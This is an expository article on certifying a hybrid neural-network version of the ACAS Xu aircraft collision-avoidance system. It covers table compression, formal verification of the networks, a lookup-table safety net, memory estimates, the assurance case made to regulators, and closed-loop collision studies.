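# The hybrid neural-network ACAS Xu: a certification case study from DEEL and ANITI in Toulouse

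## The collision-avoidance system and the certification problem

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It monitors nearby traffic and advises a turn when another aircraft comes too close. It belongs to the ACAS X family of successors to TCAS, the system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. Its designers stored its decision logic in very large tables of numbers, and researchers have tried to replace these tables with small neural networks. A group of engineers and researchers, most of them in and around Toulouse, asked how to certify such a replacement for flight. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), they proposed a hybrid controller in which networks make most of the decisions and stored pieces of the tables make the rest.

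### From an encounter to an advisory

ACAS Xu describes every encounter from the position of the aircraft that carries it, called the ownship. The other aircraft is called the intruder. Five inputs define the encounter as seen from above, and a sixth, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, accounts for height. The seventh is the system's previous advisory, which helps keep its advice consistent from one second to the next. The grid sizes below come from *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

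| Input | Values on the grid |
|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | 41 |
| Angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | 39 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | 39 |
| Ownship speed | 12 |
| Intruder speed | 12 |
| Time to loss of vertical separation | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

Every second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second, so even a strong turn takes a minute to reverse the aircraft's course.

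The hard computation happens long before the flight. The designers model encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with given probabilities and costs, and solve it by dynamic programming. The result is a lookup table that holds, for each grid point, the expected cost of each of the five advisories. In flight the system takes the grid point *s* nearest to the measured encounter, reads the five costs *C(s, a)* and gives the advisory *a* with the lowest one:

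a* = arg min C(s, a)

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, state the same rule with scores instead of costs, so the system chooses the advisory with the highest score. They also describe two refinements. Because sensors are imperfect, the system considers several possible states, weights the costs in each by that state's probability, and compares the totals. With several intruders, it computes the costs for each one and then either adds them or uses the worst case. Both refinements need the cost of every advisory, so a table that stored only the best advisory could not support them.

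### Why the tables had to shrink

The grid has nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues report five tables of 944 MB each, or about 4.7 GB in total, while Damour and colleagues give a figure of 4 GB. Julian and colleagues used a version with 120 million grid points in all, which its designers had already reduced by a factor of 180, from hundreds of gigabytes to a little over 2 GB. The sizes differ at least partly because the grids are different.

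Any laptop can hold 4 GB, but aircraft hardware must also be certified, which is slow and expensive, so operators would rather keep computers that have already passed. Julian and colleagues estimated that a representation under 120 MB would fit on this legacy equipment.

They trained a neural network to reproduce the table, giving the heaviest penalties to errors that could stop the best advisory from ranking first. A single network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB and picked a different advisory from the table at only 2% of the grid points. But it ran fifty times slower than a lookup, too slow for a system that may face 30 intruders and must choose an advisory within one second. So they split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one network has to run for any given state, which eliminated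 the slowdown.

In the version that later work adopted, each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. That makes 13,305 parameters per network and 598,725 in all, which again take up about 2.4 MB at four bytes each. Damour and colleagues give 150 MB for the same networks, which is hard to reconcile with the parameter count.

Julian and colleagues then tested the table and the networks in 10 million simulated encounters. The rate of near mid-air collisions was 1.45 per 10,000 encounters with the networks and 1.47 with the table. That difference is probably too small to count as an improvement, but it suggests that compression did no harm on average. The networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

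Average agreement can hide the networks' errors, because in most states the right answer is to do nothing. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where they call for a turn. Some of this disagreement may come from the tables, since the Stanford networks were trained on an earlier grid, but the networks are weakest in the states where an error could cause a collision.

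### What Reluplex proved

Simulation can test only a sample of inputs. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues, a Stanford team that included two of the networks' builders, set out to prove statements about every input in a region, including those between grid points.

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum *x* and outputs max(0, *x*), an operation known as a ReLU. The neuron is therefore either on, passing *x* unchanged, or off, outputting zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can decide whether any input produces a given kind of output. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex temporarily allows neurons to violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an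 "off" case only for neurons it has repaired repeatedly. Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

To prove a property, they used the solver to search for a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds throughout the region. They tested ten properties this way, and nine years later Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten against the tables.

| | Property | Networks tested | Result on the networks (Katz and colleagues) | Result on the five tables (Boniol and colleagues) |
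|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of clear of conflict stays below a limit | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | Fails on three |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the highest cost | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | Fails on three |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held | Holds |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held | Holds |
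| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | Fails on two |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Fails on two |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Failed | Holds on the one table it concerns |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | Holds |
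| 10 | Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | Holds |

Katz and colleagues judged the failure of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real error, because the network departed from the table, which satisfies the property. The proofs were slow, with property 6 taking about 50 hours on a single network. Katz and colleagues also note that the solver used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a result.

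Damour and colleagues thought these properties were too few to certify anything. They objected that such proofs cover only local behaviour and that nothing explicitly ties the ten properties to the published standard for ACAS Xu. The table supports their view, since six of the ten properties each apply to only one of the 45 networks. A network could satisfy all ten and still turn the wrong way in most of the encounters they don't cover.

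The failures on the tables also count against the properties, though less than they first seem to. Properties 5 and 7 fail only on tables for previous advisories to which Katz and colleagues never applied them. Properties 1 and 2 concern the size and rank of a cost, but Boniol and colleagues encoded only the winning advisory, so they must have checked a reformulation of these two properties. Even so, it is awkward to rely on safety properties when it is this unclear whether the reference system satisfies them. Damour and colleagues instead took the table itself as the requirement.

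### What certification asks for

*DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) defines certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations. In practice, a manufacturer builds that argument by following standards that the authorities already accept, though in theory it could build one from scratch. Three of these standards matter here. ARP4754A covers the development of aircraft and their systems, in which engineers write down what the system must do and divide the requirements among its parts. DO-178C covers the parts made of software, and DO-254 covers those made of electronic hardware.

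For software, the approach depends on an inspector being able to follow the steps from requirements to code. *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from the Toulouse institute ANITI, lists what DO-178C requires of code: traceability between requirements and source code, intense testing, and a tight bound on the program's maximum running time.

A neural network breaks the chain at its weights. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) contrasts deduction, in which programmers normally write the rules that govern a system, with induction, in which machine learning infers them from data. The program that multiplies a network's weights is short and ordinary, and engineers could develop it under DO-178C. But the weights determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can trace any one of the 13,305 to a requirement. The older standards have no objectives for the training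 that produced them. When Damour and colleagues wrote, a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was still drafting guidance to fill the gap.

### The people behind the Toulouse study

Two Toulouse programmes supported the work. DEEL (DEpendable and Explainable Learning) is a research project shared with Quebec that began in France in September 2018, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*. IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology research institute that helps manage DEEL, says the project has 27 partners, 15 of them from industry, and a budget of €30 million. ANITI (the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute) funds research chairs and says it launched in 2019.

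DEEL's certification workgroup first met in April 2019. It brought AI researchers together with certification specialists from aviation, the car industry, rail and energy, and Pagetti counts 48 sessions in which they taught one another about their fields. In March 2021 Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues published the group's account of the obstacles, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Pagetti lists the seven main challenges it identified: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability (whether anyone can fully state what the component should do), data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness and verifiability.

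At least seven people who wrote the white paper also co-wrote the ACAS Xu study. The study's team was strongly industrial. The SAFECOMP proceedings, edited by Habli, Sujan and Bitsch (2021), list its ten members under Scalian, IRT Saint Exupéry, Thales, Airbus, the French defence procurement agency DGA, the aerospace research agency ONERA, Apsys and Collins Aerospace. Six gave IRT Saint Exupéry as a second affiliation. ANITI and DEEL appear only in the acknowledgments, as sources of funding and support.

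The corresponding author was Claire Pagetti of ONERA, who held ANITI's CertifAI chair on certification. According to ANITI, the chair's two main subjects were implementing learned systems safely on new processors and formally verifying safe behaviour at system level. In November 2023 the CertifAI slides announced a successor, CertifEmbAI, with more emphasis on embedded hardware. That chair now exists, and ANITI's page lists Pagetti as principal investigator with Mélanie Ducoffe and Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus, the chair's main industrial partner. ACAS Xu is one of its four use cases. Gauffriau was also an author of the 2021 study.

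Pagetti's slides call ACAS Xu the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)", and its difficulty had little to do with why it was chosen. The network only has to imitate a table whose correct answers are already known. Because the table states the wanted advisory at every grid point, it largely removes the third of the seven challenges, specifiability. Data quality is also easier to ensure, because the engineers can train on the whole table and need not ask whether a sample represents it. Damour and colleagues even encouraged overfitting, normally a fault, because they wanted the network to memorise the table. The workgroup's other case, a camera system that reads railway signals, is harder to specify because nobody can write down the right answer for every image a train might meet. For that case, the group had to start with the question of how to specify and validate a dataset.

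## How the hybrid controller works and what was measured

The hybrid controller combines a set of neural networks that compute the costs of the five advisories, a safety net that holds pieces of the lookup table, and a check module that switches between the two according to where the encounter lies. Before any flight, Damour and colleagues trained the networks on the table, tested them region by region, and kept the table's entries for each region where a network failed. Avionics designers regularly use an approved fallback in this way.

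### Training on the whole table

A network of ReLU neurons computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. It needs few neurons to follow a gentle slope but many to reproduce a sudden jump. The table's costs jump in two places. They rise quickly from 0 to 15,000 at distances below 5,000 ft. When the previous advisory was a turn, the cost of the clear-of-conflict advisory is 4,000 higher in some states than in neighbouring ones.

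This offset is probably a penalty that Julian and colleagues describe, which stops the system from ending an alert too early when the two aircraft, flying straight on, would pass within 4,000 ft of each other. They removed the penalty from their training data and added it back by formula after the network had run. Damour and colleagues instead looked for a network architecture that could fit the jumps.

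The group wanted the networks to memorise the table, so it trained them on every grid point and measured accuracy on the same points. The accuracy figures therefore do not measure performance on inputs between grid points.

The group compared regression, in which the network predicts the five costs, with classification, in which it predicts the advisory directly. The group also compared networks with layers of constant width (regular50) with networks whose layers narrow towards the output (decreasing128 and decreasing256, named after their widest layer). Accuracy is the percentage of grid points at which the network and the table give the same advisory.

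| Network | Training | Parameters | All distances | Below 20,000 ft | Below 500 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Stanford networks | Regression | 13,305 | 93.22 | 82.42 | 68.25 |
| regular50 | Regression | 15,855 | 95.42 | 87.44 | 71.52 |
| decreasing128 | Regression | 28,229 | 95.81 | 89.18 | 75.62 |
| decreasing256 | Regression | 111,173 | 96.33 | 90.82 | 79.74 |
| decreasing256 | Classification | 111,173 | 76.06 | 76.08 | 86.43 |

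Distant intruders raise the overall accuracy figures. Beyond 10,000 ft, 95% of the table's advisories are clear of conflict. Below 5,000 ft, only 15% are, and 74% are strong turns. All four regression networks lose accuracy as the intruder gets closer, and below 500 ft the earlier networks disagree with the table at almost a third of the points. Damour and colleagues found that the advisories' costs are very close at this range, so a small error can change which one is lowest. For the same reason, many of these mistakes add little to the expected cost.

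The classification network has the worst accuracy overall and the best below 500 ft. Damour and colleagues rejected classification, suggesting that shallow networks cannot easily reproduce the square edges of the table's decision regions. That may be true, but there also seems to have been a problem with the training. The network's accuracy is about 76% both overall and below 20,000 ft, so it must be about 76% beyond 20,000 ft too. A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would probably score at least 95% at that range. A better-trained classifier might have been useful at short range, although it would not provide the costs that ACAS Xu needs to combine several intruders.

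The group continued with regular50 and decreasing128, which come close to the best accuracy with far fewer parameters than decreasing256. The published descriptions of these networks do not match their reported parameter counts. Regular50 is described as having six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which would give 13,305 parameters, and the layers listed for decreasing128 would give 11,717. Adding one hidden layer, as wide as the first, to each of the three new networks gives exactly the reported counts, so the published lists probably omit a layer.

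### Checking the networks box by box

To cover the inputs between grid points, Damour and colleagues divided the input space into boxes. A box *B* is a product of intervals, one for each of *p* inputs, whose ends are neighbouring grid values:

B = [l₁, u₁] × … × [lₚ, uₚ]

Let *N(B)* be the set of advisories that the network gives anywhere in the box, and *T(B)* the set that the table gives at its corners. The network passes if it satisfies Property 1:

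N(B) ⊆ T(B)

With five inputs, the grid has about 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues checked 304,000 of them in three dimensions (distance, angle and relative heading) by fixing the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, or about 260 and 245 knots. They chose this pair because it is the worst case "most of the time", but do not report how often. They considered only horizontal advisories and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero, which left 40 of the 45 networks unchecked.

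The check began with DeepPoly, a fast program that computes bounds on a network's outputs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced it in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). For every neuron, DeepPoly stores an interval of possible values and two linear bounds that depend on earlier neurons. If a neuron's input *x* is always positive or always negative in the box, the bounds are exact. If *x* can lie anywhere from a negative *l* to a positive *u*, DeepPoly uses the straight line *u(x − l)/(u − l)* as the upper bound on the neuron's output. The lower bound is either 0 or *x*, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two bounds.

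An example from Singh and colleagues shows that DeepPoly's bounds can be tighter than intervals but still inexact. Two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, range from −1 to 1. One neuron computes max(0, *x₁ + x₂*), another computes max(0, *x₁ − x₂*), and the next layer adds the results. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, so intervals alone give an upper bound of 4 for the sum. DeepPoly's upper bounds for the two neurons are ½(*x₁ + x₂*) + 1 and ½(*x₁ − x₂*) + 1. Adding them cancels *x₂* and leaves *x₁* + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. DeepPoly could therefore prove that the sum stays below 3.5 but not below 2.5, although both are true.

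A failed DeepPoly proof thus leaves the question open. For those boxes, Damour and colleagues used two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes Planet as a combination of two standard tools, a satisfiability solver and linear programming. The satisfiability solver searches through combinations of yes-or-no choices, in this case whether each neuron is "on" or "off". Before each new choice, a linear program tests whether any input could still fit the choices made so far. If none can, Planet finds a small group of choices that caused the conflict and rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Given enough time, it either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none.

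| Network | DeepPoly time | Proved by DeepPoly | Exact solvers' time | Failed boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Stanford networks | 14 min | 77.2% | 63 h | 24,057 | 7.9% |
| regular50 | 15 min | 78.7% | 48 h | 6,912 | 2.3% |
| decreasing128 | 16 min | 78.2% | 56 h | 1,664 | 0.5% |

DeepPoly took about 3 milliseconds per box, while the exact solvers averaged about 3 seconds. DeepPoly alone would have made the three sets of networks look equally good. But of the 65,000 to 69,000 boxes it left undecided, the exact solvers found that 35% failed for the earlier networks, 11% for regular50 and 2.5% for decreasing128. The older training grid may explain part of the earlier networks' poor result.

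DeepPoly succeeded where the costs are far apart, but the slow solvers had to handle the difficult and more important boxes, where ACAS Xu orders a turn. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to allow for rounding errors, which Reluplex does not fully do, so some of the most important proofs may depend on the less rigorous arithmetic.

Rounding is still a problem for newer tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that still uses the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark. The organisers tightened their rules on numerical tolerance this year, but they warn that a counterexample very close to a property's boundary can still change from valid to invalid depending on the details of the computation. Speed has probably improved more than the handling of rounding. The winning program, α,β-CROWN,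 combines linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's with case splitting and runs on graphics processors, so the exact stage would likely take much less than two days now.

The failure counts call for some caution. ANITI slides from 2023 include a check of the earlier networks on the same number of boxes, again with both speeds fixed. In that check, 254,670 boxes passed, which leaves 49,330 that did not, about twice the number published in 2021. The slides contain no explanation for the difference.

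### Choosing between the networks and the table in flight

In an example box with invented bounds, the intruder is 6,000 to 7,000 ft away, 20 to 30 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose, and flying in nearly the opposite direction. The table gives weak right at five of the eight corners and strong right at the other three, so *T(B)* = {weak right, strong right}. The solvers search the box for any point where the network gives clear of conflict, weak left or strong left. In this example, they prove that there is none.

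In flight, the system measures an intruder at 6,400 ft and 24 degrees to the left. The check module compares the measurement with its list of failed boxes and finds no match. The network computes a cost for each of the five advisories, and the system gives the one with the lowest cost.

If the solvers had found a single point, at 6,900 ft, where the network gives clear of conflict, Damour and colleagues would have put the whole box on the list. The safety net would then supply the advisory everywhere in the box, including at 6,400 ft, where the network may have been right. This is cautious, and it keeps the check module simple, because the module only has to compare the measurement with stored bounds.

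### How closely Property 1 follows the table

In 87% of boxes, the lookup table (LUT) gives a single advisory, and a network that satisfies Property 1 must give the same one throughout the box. In the other 13%, the network may give any of the corners' advisories at any point. Property 1 therefore guarantees less than Damour and colleagues claim when they write that their method guarantees outputs "exactly the same as LUT".

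In the example above, the network could depart slightly from the table by giving weak right very close to a corner where the table gives strong right. But if the corners of a box include both strong left and strong right, the network could turn left where the table gives a right turn at the nearest corner, and still pass.

The accuracy figures suggest that such differences are common. decreasing128 disagrees with the table at 4.2% of grid points but fails in only 0.5% of boxes, so many of the disagreements probably lie in boxes that passed. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure covers all speeds, while the box check covers only one pair of speeds.

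Another gap arises when ACAS Xu averages the costs over several possible states to allow for sensor error. Suppose two equally likely states lie at corners *P* and *Q* of a box. The costs below are invented and leave out the weak turns, whose costs are higher throughout.

| | Strong left | Strong right | Clear of conflict | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table at *P* | 10 | 54 | 25 | Strong left |
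| Table at *Q* | 50 | 10 | 25 | Strong right |
| **Table, average** | 30 | 32 | 25 | Clear of conflict |
| Network at *P* | 10 | 54 | 45 | Strong left |
| Network at *Q* | 50 | 10 | 45 | Strong right |
| **Network, average** | 30 | 32 | 45 | Strong left |

Averaging the table's costs at the two corners gives clear of conflict, an advisory that neither corner gives on its own. Averaging the network's costs gives a strong left turn, even though the network gives the same advisory as the table at both corners and can satisfy Property 1 throughout the box. This can happen because the average depends on how large the costs are, and Property 1 constrains only which cost is lowest. The same problem can arise when the system adds up the costs for several intruders.

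A network that interpolated the table's costs perfectly would also fail Property 1. Halfway between *P* and *Q*, it would give clear of conflict, an advisory that no corner of the box gives. For a box that passed, the property guarantees that the network's advisory at any single state is one that at least one corner gives.

### How much memory the design needs

Damour and colleagues give the controller's total size as 103.2 MB with the earlier networks, 122.7 MB with regular50 and 217.8 MB with decreasing128. Nearly all of this is the networks. The totals are far too high, apparently because a factor of 45 was applied twice. The parameter totals in the same table already cover all 45 networks, and at four bytes per parameter they come to 2.28, 2.72 and 4.85 MB (counting 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte). Multiplying these sizes by 45 again gives almost exactly the published ones. Katz and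 colleagues also put the earlier networks at under 3 MB, and ANITI's slides give 3 MB.

The paper also gives two sets of sizes for the failed boxes. Each box has a lower and an upper corner with three coordinates each, so it takes 24 bytes at four bytes per coordinate. Multiplying this by the box counts gives 564, 162 and 39 kB, which match the paper's table. The running text instead gives 974, 4.1 and 4.0 kB.

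Even the correct figures include only the memory for the boxes' bounds, but the safety net must also store the costs. The lookup table uses two bytes per cost, so storing five costs at each of a box's eight corners takes at most 80 bytes per box, and less when neighbouring boxes share corners. The following estimate includes this memory.

| Size in MB | Earlier networks | regular50 | decreasing128 |
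|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Bounds of failed boxes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Stored costs, at most | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Total, at most** | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Published total | 103.2 | 122.7 | 217.8 |

The correction helps the design because all three controllers now fit easily within the 120 MB limit for older avionics. By the published totals, only the one with the earlier networks would. There is also little need for the pruning and quantization that Damour and colleagues suggest for shrinking the networks further.

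The safety net adds little to the published totals, so the smallest networks give the smallest controllers. With the corrected sizes, however, the earlier networks each need a safety net about as large as the network itself, and regular50 may give the smallest controller.

That ranking holds for one pair of speeds. Covering every pair would require 121 times as many boxes, each with five coordinates per corner instead of three. If each network's failure rate and the check module's storage method stayed the same, the bounds alone would take about 111 MB for the earlier networks, 32 MB for regular50 and 8 MB for decreasing128. The larger, more accurate decreasing128 would then probably give the smallest controller.

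## The argument made to the regulator

A small controller is useful only if the authorities approve it, and in 2021 there was no accepted standard for justifying a neural network on an aircraft. The Toulouse group therefore wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The group wanted to show that the networks meet the system's safety requirements and that engineers developed them with enough discipline to make dangerous errors unlikely. The full case has 120 elements and addresses the objectives of ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* contains three parts of the case.

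### The notation

The notation comes from RESSAC, a European project that coordinated industry's contribution to "Overarching Properties", a US Federal Aviation Administration initiative for an alternative route to certification. Like other notations for assurance cases, it goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 analysis of everyday arguments.

| Element | Role | Example from the ACAS Xu case |
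|---|---|---|
| Claim | A conclusion, or a step towards one | The requirements for the subsystem are valid |
| Reasoning | The link between a claim and what supports it | Engineers test the requirements in a simulated environment |
| Evidence | A document or result at the bottom of the argument | The formal check of Property 1 in each box |
| Backing | A reason to trust the reasoning | The lookup tables are part of a published standard |
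| Defeater | A circumstance in which the conclusion could be false | A correct imitation of the table may not be enough |
| Context | Definitions and limits of the argument | The description of the hybrid architecture |

Defeaters are useful to an inspector because they force the engineers to write down a reason to doubt their own conclusion and then answer it.

### What evidence the published parts use

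One part of the argument supports the claim that the engineers have captured the requirements for ACAS Xu by giving each component of the hybrid controller its own requirement. The networks must satisfy Property 1, which allows them only the advisories that the table gives at the corners of a box. The safety net must reproduce the table's decisions at the chosen worst-case speeds, and the check module must switch to the table wherever Property 1 fails. Damour and colleagues also mention 15 performance criteria, such as a limit on false alarms, from SESAR, the European air traffic management programme, but don't develop them.

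The backing for this part, that the tables are standardized requirements, cites DO-385/ED-256. That document covers ACAS Xa and Xo, the versions for large crewed aircraft. ACAS Xu has its own standard, DO-386/ED-275, which the bibliography lists by title. The mistaken citation is easy to correct, but an inspector would probably object to it because the whole case depends on the authority of the tables.

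The part on robustness adapts an argument pattern from the University of York. Its main claim is that the engineers have identified and mitigated the real situations in which the networks are not robust. Four pieces of evidence support it:

- Property 1 is correctly defined.
- The boxes correctly divide the input space.
- The solvers checked Property 1 in each box.
- The controller switches to the safety net when appropriate.

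The solver results are the most solid evidence in the case, but the group checked less than 1% of the boxes, while the argument is about the whole input space. This part of the case also includes nothing to show that the solvers are correct, although at least one of them is open to rounding errors. "Property 1 is correctly defined" is a claim rather than evidence, and it needs its own argument.

The last published part concerns validation, which means checking that the requirements are the right ones, rather than verifying that the system meets them. The evidence is that the training data are complete and representative, and that the group tests the requirements in simulation. The claim about the data is easy to support because the group trains on the entire table. The backing is again the published standard.

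### The table as the requirement

Damour and colleagues treat the standardized table as the requirement, so a network is correct if it agrees with the table. All three parts depend on this step.

Using the table as the reference solves a problem that two of the team had described a year earlier. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that engineers usually can't write a complete specification for a network and have only a set of examples, which leaves the behaviour between the examples open. With the table, a program can find every grid point where the network differs from the reference, without human judgement. Regulators have already recognised the standard, so they need not reassess whether its collision-avoidance logic is good enough.

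The argument depends on the table being safe, the chosen speeds covering the worst case, and Property 1 being the right test of agreement. The first assumption is the hardest to defend in absolute terms, because the table's designers deliberately accepted some risk by minimising an expected cost that includes needless alerts as well as collisions. A perfect copy of the table would have the same risk and repeat any mistakes its designers made.

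Damour and colleagues partly acknowledge this. Their defeater is that a correct implementation of the table by neural networks may not be enough to validate the requirements, because machine learning is opaque. They respond by running the networks and the real table through the same simulated encounters and comparing how the aircraft behave. Pagetti (2022) lists the simulator among the workgroup's results, but the 2021 study contains no results from it and leaves subsystem-level simulation for later.

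The reply answers one worry well. Property 1 constrains each advisory separately, so small, permitted differences could add up over a whole encounter, and a simulation could reveal that. But the simulation still uses the table as the reference. If the table's advisories lead two aircraft to collide and the network's do the same, the comparison shows no difference. To validate the table, engineers need a criterion that does not come from it, such as whether the aircraft stay apart.

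### Advisories that conflicted with a safety theorem

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, applied such a criterion to an earlier relative of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that tells pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend. They used a prototype of its tables called run 13.

Jeannin and colleagues assumed that both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, that the intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate, and that the pilot obeys an advisory within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. Under these assumptions, they worked out every path the ownship could follow and which intruders would come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of it. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that the advisory is safe for all other intruders.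 They then compared the result with the tables' advisories at all 648 billion stored states, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores.

A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition and another available advisory would have met it. When an advisory had to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, about 15 billion of the 196 billion states were counterexamples. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. A second test therefore considered whether a later advisory could still prevent the collision, which left between 32 and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, or at most 0.14% of all states. Not all of these are dangerous either, because the conditions are stricter than necessary.

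Some were real faults, however. In one example, the intruder is 4,000 ft away and 600 ft higher, and the aircraft approach each other at 200 ft/s. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min and the intruder is descending at 1,500 ft/min. In the 20 seconds before they meet, the ownship would climb 660 ft and the intruder would descend 500 ft, so the ownship would pass 560 ft above. But the table's advisory is not to climb. If the pilot levels off and no later advisory corrects the mistake, the intruder descends to almost exactly the ownship's height. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour independently in simulation and was changing it.

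This shows that tables made in much the same way can contain dangerous advisories, and that a test of agreement with the table would never find them. It is not direct evidence against the ACAS Xu tables, which are for horizontal turns and were standardized several years later. The closest evidence on ACAS Xu itself is the comparison by Boniol and colleagues, in which four of ten published safety properties failed on at least one table, though it is unclear how much those failures matter.

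### Following whole encounters

Engineers use closed-loop verification to learn whether a system prevents collisions. They have to follow an encounter from start to finish because each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next measurement and so the next advisory.

Before the hybrid controller existed, Clavière and colleagues developed a method for proving that encounters are safe. Their program starts with a small box of possible encounters. For each second of flight, one tool computes a region certain to contain every position the aircraft could reach. Another tool computes bounds on the network's five outputs, and the program uses them to list every advisory the network might give. Each possible advisory starts a new branch. The number of branches could grow fivefold every second, so the program merges similar ones and keeps at most five. If the intruder never comes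 within 500 ft of the ownship in any branch before leaving sensor range, every encounter in the box is safe. Merging makes the regions larger than necessary, so the program can fail to prove that a safe encounter is safe.

They divided the possible encounters into 198,764 boxes by the intruder's position and heading, and split any box they couldn't prove safe into eight smaller ones, at most twice. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3% of the initial states safe, and the other 9.7% remained undecided. Most of the difficulty came from intruders approaching from the front left or front right, where the proof covered only about 75% of the states.

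In the chosen set-up, the intruder first appears 8,000 ft away and, if head-on, would reach the collision zone in less than six seconds, so some of these encounters may be impossible for any controller to resolve. Clavière and colleagues suggested that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller in the states they had not proved safe. The hybrid controller makes a similar switch, but in states where the network's output differs from the table's, which may not be where collisions happen.

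Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets of states. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see which earlier states would have produced the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no such states remained, or until the aircraft were so far apart that the encounter had not yet begun. To keep the number of runs finite, they rounded the inputs, for example speeds to 100 ft/s. Whenever they traced a collision back to the start of an encounter, they replayed that encounter on the original networks without rounding.

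| | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| System | The 5 early Stanford networks for aircraft at the same altitude | All 45 early Stanford networks |
| Ownship speed | 700 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 600 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Distance at the start | 8,000 ft | More than 60,760 ft |
| Check for collisions | Continuous | Once per second |
| Result | 90.3% of initial states proved safe | Real collisions, usually found within a minute |

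Bak and Tran found these collisions under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advisories and an intruder that flew straight. In one case, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range but still could not avoid it. In another, the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In a third, the network switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

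The result is strong evidence against using the early networks on their own, but weaker evidence against the hybrid controller, because Bak and Tran tested the networks without a safety net and did not test the table in the same encounters. The slow ownship would probably collide under the table too, if the table has the same limit on range. The other two faults might disappear if the networks disagree with the table in those encounters and the check module switches to the table. Running the same search on the table would show which collisions come from compressing the table into networks and which from the original logic.

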